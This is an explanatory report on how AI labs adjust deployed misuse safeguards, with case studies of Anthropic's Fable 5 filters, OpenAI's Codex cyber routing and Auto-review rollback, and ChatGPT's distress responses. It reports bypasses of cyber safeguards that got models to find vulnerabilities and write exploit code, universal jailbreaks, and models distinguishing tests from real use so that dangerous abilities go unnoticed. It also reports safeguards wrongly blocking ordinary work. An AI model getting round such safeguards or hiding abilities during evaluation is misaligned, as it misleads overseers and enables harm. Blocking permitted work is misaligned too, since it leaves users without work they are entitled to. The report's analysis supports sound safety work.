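# Adjusting AI Safeguards After Deployment: Evidence from Misuse and Overblocking

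## What are deployed AI safeguards, and why do they need revising?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies that offer them to the public use safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use of a model after its release. Some safeguards are trained into the model. Others are separate filters, checks on who holds an account, or searches through past conversations for signs of abuse. Developers apply the strictest safeguards to requests for help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

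Safeguards let some dangerous requests through and block some harmless ones, such as a student's question about how a virus enters a cell. Many of these failures become apparent only after release, when millions of people start using the model. The developers then have to decide whether to tighten the safeguard, loosen it or leave it alone.

### The layers around a model

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several in the hope that one will stop what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this defence in depth and describe it as covering a model's training, its release as a product and the monitoring that follows. Two leading labs describe similar combinations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists trained refusals, classifiers, offline detection and the disruption of threats. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models,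 lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

The innermost layer is refusal training. Human raters score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so changing what the model refuses means training it again.

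Safety classifiers are smaller automated systems outside the model that score a request or an answer for danger and trigger a block when the score is too high. Older designs used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic merged the two into a single classifier that scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the answer as the model produces it. The classifier keeps the prompt in view because some answers look harmless without the question. Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic first screens traffic with a probe, a small formula that needs little computation because it uses numbers the main model already computes as it processes text. In a month-long trial on live traffic, ending on January 1, 2026, the probe passed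 about 5.5% of traffic on to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

When a safeguard blocks a model from answering a request, the system can send the request to a less capable model instead, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. If the block was a mistake, the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

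Account checks apply to the person rather than the request. A lab can verify that a customer is, for example, a working security researcher and loosen safeguards for them, which is known as trusted access. It can also tighten them. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and may reduce the sensitivity again after a period with few or no violations. Labs also review past traffic for patterns that no single request would reveal. This review happens too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can lead a lab to close an account or improve a filter.

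A lab has to retrain the model to change its refusals, but not to change the other safeguards. Fallback rules and filter sensitivity are settings that the lab can adjust directly. Changing what a classifier blocks takes longer, because the lab has to prepare new training examples and retrain the classifier, but classifiers are small, which makes retraining them quicker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained an improved classifier within weeks of a report that outside researchers had got past the old one. Each probe is fitted to the internal numbers of one model, so a new model needs a new probe, but a lab can replace a probe without changing the model.

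### Thresholds and errors

A classifier gives each request a score and blocks requests that score above a threshold, which the lab has to choose. Any threshold leaves two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and a pattern of such errors is called overblocking. A false negative, or missed misuse, is a harmful request that gets through. If the lab lowers the threshold, the classifier blocks more harmful and harmless requests, so false negatives fall and false positives rise. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

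Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put numbers on this trade. The team, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. A wrong flag on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a wrong flag on a harmless security question that resembles an attack had a weight of 2, and a missed attack had a weight of 5. In an earlier version the weight for missed attacks was 1. Going from 1 to 5 cut the share of short attack prompts that one probe design missed from 16.7% to 8.6%. It also raised the share of harmless security questions that the probe flagged from 2.0% to 6.7%, and of ordinary requests from 0.2% to 0.7%. (The weights also determined which of 100 training runs the team kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.)

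A better classifier can reduce both misuse and overblocking. When Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers with the new system, refusals fell from 0.073% of live traffic to 0.050%. Testers trying to break the safeguards found 0.0051 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from 0.0187. The new figure is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, where the old rate would have produced three or four. An improvement is therefore believable, but its size is very uncertain.

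Which version of a classifier is better also depends on where the threshold is set. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting classifiers reason before answering improved their overall accuracy. But when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless text, one safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful text without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. A lab that chose between the two versions on overall accuracy could easily have deployed the one that missed more harmful text at that threshold.

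When missing a harmful request could be catastrophic, a lab may deliberately have its classifier block some requests that are probably harmless, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. The margin also protects against some jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may get past the block on requests in the margin, which are nearly all harmless, but not the block on dangerous ones.

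Many requests near the boundary are dual-use, meaning they could serve either legitimate work or harm. A request to find the flaws in a piece of code can read the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. No threshold can supply that information if the text of the request lacks it, which is one reason for account checks.

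Dual-use requests also make false positives harder to count. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and for Fable 5 that scope includes virology, toxicology and molecular design. If the classifier blocks a virologist's harmless request about vaccine research, the block doesn't count as a false positive under this definition. Readers therefore need to know how a lab defines false positives to interpret its figures.

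### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, for a total of 100. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests stops 95 of them. If it also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, that adds about 10,000 wrong blocks a day, so less than 1% of all its blocks are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* dominates the result:

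| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Catching every harmful request barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold raises that share to about 9%, and cutting it a hundredfold raises it to nearly half. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is a fair assumption. Cunningham and colleagues report total refusal rates of 0.05% for their newest system and 0.38% for an early one, whose rate was high enough to limit its practical use. The assumed frequency of harmful requests is less certain. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about half the blocks made by the classifier in the first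 row would be correct.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a site produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms. An AI filter blocks automatically, so its false alarms instead affect the users whose harmless requests are blocked and whoever has to search the flagged traffic for real cases.

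None of this would show up on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where 99.9% of the same classifier's blocks would be correct. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), warns about this gap between balanced tests and real traffic. It recalculates its results for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful, which are all far higher rates than the one assumed here.

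A filter that makes about 105 wrong blocks for every right one may still be justified if the harm is a pathogen, but not if it is a rude poem. The wrong blocks also fall more heavily on some users than others. At the stricter of the two settings that Kramár and colleagues tried, their probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary requests. The average rate of wrong blocks across all traffic can therefore be tiny even when people in one profession run into the filter every week.

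### What tests before release miss

Labs test their models and filters before release, but they can't easily settle the threshold then, partly because the tests are much smaller than real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests has a 99% chance of not showing up in a test of 1,000, but happens about 100 times a day in a service with 10 million daily requests.

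Jones and colleagues found a partial way around that limit. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning, but a tenfold error is large when setting a threshold. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

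Safeguards often don't perform in use as they did in testing. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tried them on very long ones, such as a request attached to whole libraries of code. A standard design that missed 10% of short attacks missed 88% of long ones. Another design flagged about 1% of ordinary short requests but 82% of harmless long ones. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder mismatch. They set two systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and on live traffic the two refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

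The way people use a model also changes over time. A beta test narrows the gap between test prompts and real ones, but Jones and colleagues note that it can't account for later shifts. The danger of a given request changes too. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw back then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. A filter that was right to block something at launch can therefore become too strict even if nobody changes it.

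Safeguards also need revising because some users try to get past them, and a threshold set before release can only reflect the attacks people had thought of by then. According to developers' own figures, which Bengio and colleagues collected in 2025, attackers with ten tries at a model still succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, which uses specially built inputs to get round safeguards. In a large paid testing programme for one version of Anthropic's classifiers, nobody found a jailbreak that worked fully on every target question. Expert testers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

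So labs need field evidence, meaning what they learn from real use after release, but there isn't much of it yet. Bengio and colleagues found important gaps in knowledge of how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because models change too quickly for researchers to test them under realistic conditions.

Drug regulators have worked with similar limits for decades. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no one in a 3,000-patient trial will have it. Trials also tend to exclude people who will later take the medicine, such as pregnant women or patients with several other illnesses. Regulators and manufacturers therefore keep monitoring medicines for harm after they reach the market, a practice known as pharmacovigilance. As evidence comes in, they revise the label, the official text for prescribers on a medicine's uses, risks and limits. Usually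 they add a warning, but regulators have also softened or removed warnings that later evidence did not support.

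## What did Anthropic change in Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and on what evidence?

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a lab revising its safeguards after release. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic launched the model with unusually broad filters, tightened one of them under pressure from the US government, and then loosened its filters for biology and cybersecurity. Finally, it paused public releases of new frontier models until its filters improve. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, and several measure something narrower than they appear to.

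| Date (2026) | Change | What prompted it | Direction | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with a wide safety margin | Tests of the model's abilities | Strict from the start | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | Amazon's report of a bypass, then US export controls | Tighter | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | Known overblocking | Looser | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
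| September 1 | New cyber rules and classifier, in Fable 5.1 | Customer feedback | Mostly looser | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session |
| November 30 | Pause on general releases | Misuse filters that need improvement | Tighter | New models wait for better filters |

### A strict launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which it gave only to a small group of vetted organisations. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It still set a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened with almost every biology question.

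Tests of the model's abilities provided the evidence for such strictness. In one, Anthropic asked it to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The model beat specialised systems, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Doctors use this virus to carry gene therapies into cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's filters were also tested. An open competition with cash rewards produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first session.

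Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked too much, and to loosen it later. The company wrote in August that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The loosening was therefore planned from the beginning and didn't depend on finding that the risk was lower than expected.

On launch day, Anthropic estimated that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. That number is hard to interpret. It comes from early data, collected before the general public had used the model. It counts sessions, and a session can be one question or a whole day's work. It includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, so it could be under 5% even if a biologist saw a fallback in nearly every session.

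Users soon complained, posting examples of the cyber and biology filters firing. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the filters "quite sensitive" but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to set them that way. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a hidden limit on AI development work did more damage to the company's reputation, and that Anthropic soon withdrew it. By August the overblocking had become a running joke. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes one observer's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reports that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task.

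*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the filters also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because the system refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic had introduced that rule partly to help it find new jailbreaks and false positives.

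None of these complaints shows how common the problem was. They establish that the filters blocked harmless work, which Anthropic had predicted anyway.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

The first change after launch went in the other direction. Researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way to get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the findings.

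On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told the outlet that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals in the United States or abroad from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Fable, which had been available to the public for three days, was offline by about 10 p.m.

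Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on the problem. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the safety issue and that Fable would go "back into general release".

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behavior described in Amazon's report. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but the company gave no figure for the increase.

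### Did the evidence justify tightening?

Anthropic checked whether the bypass had given the Amazon researchers anything they could not have got elsewhere. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

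Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, examined the flaw and found the jailbreak easy, but Kahn (2026) reports that she thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

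There are reasons not to rely on this evidence too heavily. Anthropic had a large commercial stake in the answer. Its comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in one report, so it can show that those results were unremarkable, but not what a determined attacker would have got by trying the same method on harder targets. A bypass that is easy to find is a weakness in the filter, whatever the first attempt produced. Anthropic's accounts of the results also seem to differ. According to Windows Report, the company maintained that its safeguards had stopped the researchers from producing working exploit code, but its later account includes a demonstration of an exploit. The two may be compatible, since a demonstration can fall well short of a usable attack. The government may also have known things that it did not publish.

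The safety case for tightening the classifier looks weak on the public evidence. Weaker models could produce the same results, and Anthropic's account includes no attack that used the technique. The practical case was much stronger, because Sacks had made lifting the controls conditional on a fix. Leaving the classifier alone would probably have kept the model offline for everyone. Users seem to have accepted more false positives mainly to get Fable back.

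The 99% figure doesn't change this assessment much, because it covers only one technique, and a classifier trained against a technique should do well against it. A variation of the technique might get past the classifier more often. Judging the tradeoff requires knowing how much harm the new classifier prevents and how many more harmless requests it blocks, and Anthropic published neither.

In June, a finding by one of Anthropic's business partners ended in a 90-minute ultimatum. The episode did lead to better channels for evidence. Anthropic opened a programme through which security researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks, announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

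### Loosening the biology filter

On August 7 Anthropic introduced a narrower biology classifier, which it had retrained on rewritten rules. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Dual-use fields such as virology still triggered a fallback, which left the model unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development. (The fallback itself had improved, since these requests now went to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.)

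Anthropic still believed that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could find nowhere else. Its case for loosening the safeguards was that the new classifier could better distinguish a patient's question from a weapon-maker's. Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment on the new rules, and it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It did not report how often the classifier missed such content, which makes the check weak evidence in a field where Anthropic itself says misuse could be catastrophic.

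Anthropic did report that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products in its own testing. This gives a rough idea of how broad the launch filter was. If the new classifier works as intended, about 85% of the old fallbacks in those tests were on questions that Anthropic is now content to let Fable 5 answer.

But the false-positive rate after an 85% reduction depends on what it was before. Suppose the old classifier wrongly blocked 1,000 questions and the new one wrongly blocks 150, a reduction of 85%. If those came from 2,000 harmless questions, the false-positive rate fell from 50% to 7.5%, and people would still run into the filter often. If they came from 100,000, it fell from 1% to 0.15%, and most people would never notice the filter.

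The figure also gives no information about missed misuse. Turning the classifier off would have cut fallbacks by 100%.

The 85% figure has referred to two different things. In August, it was the drop in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* used the same figure for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine only. The classifier still blocks dual-use research, so if that research made up much of the original total, fallbacks on harmless questions would have had to fall by more than 85% to bring the total down by 85%. Either dual-use research made up very little of the total, or the two figures come from different measurements.

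### Fable 5.1 and the search for vulnerabilities

Anthropic also faced growing commercial pressure over its cyber safeguards. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a more capable model with looser cyber safeguards, and presented the change as a response to customer feedback.

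Anthropic mainly changed the rules. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. The classifier still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic's reasoning, given in the model's *System Card* (2026), is that defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't. Requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (mock attacks on a system) still go to a weaker model.

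Anthropic's capability tests are consistent with its decision to treat searching for flaws differently from writing exploits. With safeguards off, Fable 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of attempts on a set of open-source projects, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which the public could already use to search source code. Fable 5.1 was much better at turning flaws into exploits, reaching the most serious grade 17 times, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Letting the public search for flaws with Fable 5.1 therefore probably adds little to what they could already do, while letting them write exploits with it would add a lot.

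The new rule also makes the July tightening look odd. The Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic deployed a classifier to block that behavior, then two months later allowed everyone to search source code for flaws. Anthropic also says, in reporting on outside tests of Fable 5.1, that its current policy permits writing inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability, which is at least close to the other behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic had learned more by September, and had released Opus 5 with the same permission in the meantime. Still, the quick reversal suggests that Anthropic deployed the July classifier more because of the export controls than because of a settled view of the risk.

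Anthropic says the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", and also that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. These are different quantities, because an intervention can be correct. The company attributes the drop in false positives partly to allowing vulnerability discovery, which the classifier was previously supposed to block. Some of the 60% therefore reflects a new definition of harmless use, and the announcement doesn't separate that from any gain in the classifier's accuracy.

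Anthropic measures the drop in interventions against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which most naturally means the July classifier that flagged more routine coding. Part of the improvement may therefore come from undoing that classifier's side effects. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the system card Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch and still expects significantly fewer false positives. Anthropic also says there that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because it kept a wider margin for the stronger model.

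For this update, Anthropic published much more about both kinds of error than it had for biology. To measure overblocking, it took real cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. This is limited field evidence, because it comes from people using other models and depends on how an automated grader classified the sessions.

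To look at missed misuse, Anthropic ran the classifiers on a set of harmful cyber requests, and they reached the top of the scale. That is reassuring about obvious cases. It can't show whether the looser rules made the filter slightly worse, because a test that a filter passes perfectly has no room to register a small difference between versions. The attacks on the safeguards are more informative:

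- An automated attacker with 400 calls to the model per session found Fable 5.1 about as hard to break as Fable 5.
- Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did end up with an exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps.
- Gray Swan, another testing company, got useful information from 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and both of those were dual-use.

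These results make it unlikely that the September changes created a major vulnerability. But the tests took place before release and used attackers Anthropic had hired or built, so they don't measure how much misuse got through once the model was in general use.

### The November release pause

Anthropic introduced the next version, Fable 5.2, on November 9. Three weeks later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

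When the company faced a similar choice in June, it launched behind a broad filter that it meant to refine later, instead of pausing. This time Anthropic was also making a political argument. The essay proposes principles for AI legislation, and Amodei presents the company's voluntary actions as showing that it believes in them. The pause is therefore harder to interpret as purely a judgement about filters than the August and September updates are.

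Over the summer, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% and cyber interventions by about 60%. These figures measure only how often the filters interrupt people. To decide whether its filters are good enough for a stronger model, a lab also has to know how much misuse they let through and how much harmless work it would have to block to stop that misuse.

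## What have other labs changed after release?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter it knew was too strict. OpenAI did something similar with its coding models, but it also had to strengthen ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began with too few limits on editing photographs of real people.

### OpenAI's cyber routing

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a grade for models that could remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. As with Fable 5, the strict treatment was based on capability tests rather than observed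 misuse.

A monitor checked conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked out cybersecurity material, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower reasoning model then determined whether that material was harmful or high-risk dual-use. OpenAI used the results to send some traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 and to track the risk from each account. People who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep using the newer model.

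OpenAI published figures on both kinds of error for the second stage, which few labs do. Security experts labelled a deliberately difficult test set of borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed. The monitor caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the answers that it should have flagged. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it did flag deserved it. OpenAI wrote that it had prioritised catching dangerous material over precision.

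Those percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer and most harmless ones are easier to recognise. They also don't measure the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags, which is the number a programmer would most want.

The monitor also missed a lot of content it should have blocked. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking it and found six complete universal jailbreaks and 132 confirmed misses. The UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. OpenAI judged that, given its other safeguards, these results didn't need to delay the launch, and it planned to fix the gaps over time. Because false positives and false negatives were both this common, the monitor needed to become more accurate, and changing its threshold alone would not have been enough.

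In Hacker News' *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user describes noticing on February 12 that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. The switch happened again even after the user had verified their identity.

OpenAI explained in *Cyber Safety*, a guide for Codex users, that the latest test version of its command-line tool showed a notice when it rerouted a request, and other versions would do so within days. OpenAI had therefore turned on the safeguard before most users could see it working. A user in the OpenAI Developer Community's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of taking the model away with "false triggers about cybersecurity".

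Other complaints were about ordinary work. A developer on the Cursor forum (2026), which serves users of a popular code editor, reported being flagged for restarting their own programs and looking through a local database. In a discussion posted by usefulposter, a commenter attributed some of the wrong flags to a bug that OpenAI seemed to have fixed. If this single account is right, some users lost access because of a fault unrelated to where OpenAI had set its thresholds.

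OpenAI wrote in its guide that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but did not say how many users it had wrongly rerouted. Like Anthropic's launch-day figure for Fable 5, this is an average over all users, and the account-level checks make it even less informative. If the system wrongly flagged 1 account in 200 and rerouted everything those users asked, only about 0.5% of traffic would be affected, but each of those users would lose the model they chose.

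As immediate remedies, the company let users report a false positive from within Codex or verify their identity through its trusted access programme. It also planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases.

Progress on that plan is hard to trace. Vaughan's blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* describes a user who was flagged in April while reorganising the interface of their own software. An OpenAI collaborator replied that the report would help to tune the classifier. OpenAI then tightened its safeguards again with the GPT-5.6 models. It wrote that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they can hinder harmless users. Since "potentially harmful" can include dual-use work, the tenfold increase could reflect many more stopped attacks, many more interrupted defenders,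 or both.

OpenAI dealt with the complaint about silent switching. In its instructions for GPT-5.6, it told users that a flagged request would pause for an additional check and that they could retry it with a weaker model. But OpenAI kept account-level checks. After a run of risky-looking requests, the system could temporarily check everything a person asked, including questions unrelated to security or biology. Activity in Codex could also lead to checks in ChatGPT. A later version of the instructions page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions account-level checks or the weaker model. OpenAI may have changed the system or only shortened the description.

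Complaints continued through August. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) collected reports of flags that carried over into unrelated sessions. Some users couldn't complete the identity check that was supposed to restore their access. These reports show that the problem persisted, but not whether it was becoming more or less common.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can face a bigger disruption. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers models as recent as GPT-6 Cyber, warns that the company may suspend a whole organisation's access if it doesn't identify its individual users. Customers must contact support to regain access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI says it is calibrating the system and expects it to affect only a small portion of traffic.

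The clearest loosening was for vetted users. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through its vetted programme, to refuse fewer dual-use requests. For everyone else, OpenAI's public guidance doesn't include a false-positive rate on live traffic before or after any of these changes, so it's impossible to tell whether months of user reports made the classifier more accurate.

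### The Codex rollback

In July 2026, OpenAI reversed a change to a different safeguard, Auto-review (also called Guardian), in four days. Auto-review is a separate AI agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. It mainly protects users from their own coding agent, while the cyber monitor protects other people from the user, but both can stop legitimate work.

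OpenAI published figures on Auto-review in the spring. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of actions that OpenAI staff had approved in real use. It also denied 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent overstepped its instructions in a damaging way. These figures give an estimate of how often Auto-review blocks acceptable actions and how often it allows damaging ones, although the first comes from real work and the second from invented cases.

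OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line tool on July 9 (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* reports that the release gave Auto-review new written instructions, after which Auto-review mistook routine actions for attacks. For example, it treated a developer's upload of code to their own private repository as data theft.

On July 13 OpenAI released version 0.144.2. According to the release note, as Vaughan quotes it, the company had restored the previous policy "after rolling back a prompting regression", meaning that a change to the instructions had made the tool worse. The note supports the account of a rollback and its cause, but it doesn't list the blocked actions, so Vaughan's report is the only source for those examples. Vaughan also presents the incident as the culmination of the complaints about cyber routing,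 but restoring Auto-review's old instructions would not have loosened the cyber classifier.

OpenAI could reverse the change quickly partly because it still had a working version to go back to. The fault was also easy to see, since developers knew at once when a routine upload failed, whereas a missed attack might have gone unnoticed for months. Repeating the spring approval test would probably have exposed a fault that blocked such common actions, although Vaughan is right that no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions will improve a safeguard of this kind.

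### ChatGPT and mental distress

A chatbot's answers can also harm people in distress. The case that got the most attention was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods.

On the same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. It also wrote that some content had got through because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. In September it introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. Some users objected to being moved away from the model they had selected, and Codex users made a similar objection five months later.

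*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October, estimates how common such conversations were and reports test results for an updated version of GPT-5. The last two columns below give the share of answers to difficult test conversations that met OpenAI's own standard.

| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
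|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real traffic had fallen by 65% for the first two groups and 80% for the third. It didn't publish the starting rates, so the number of unsatisfactory answers that remained is unknown.

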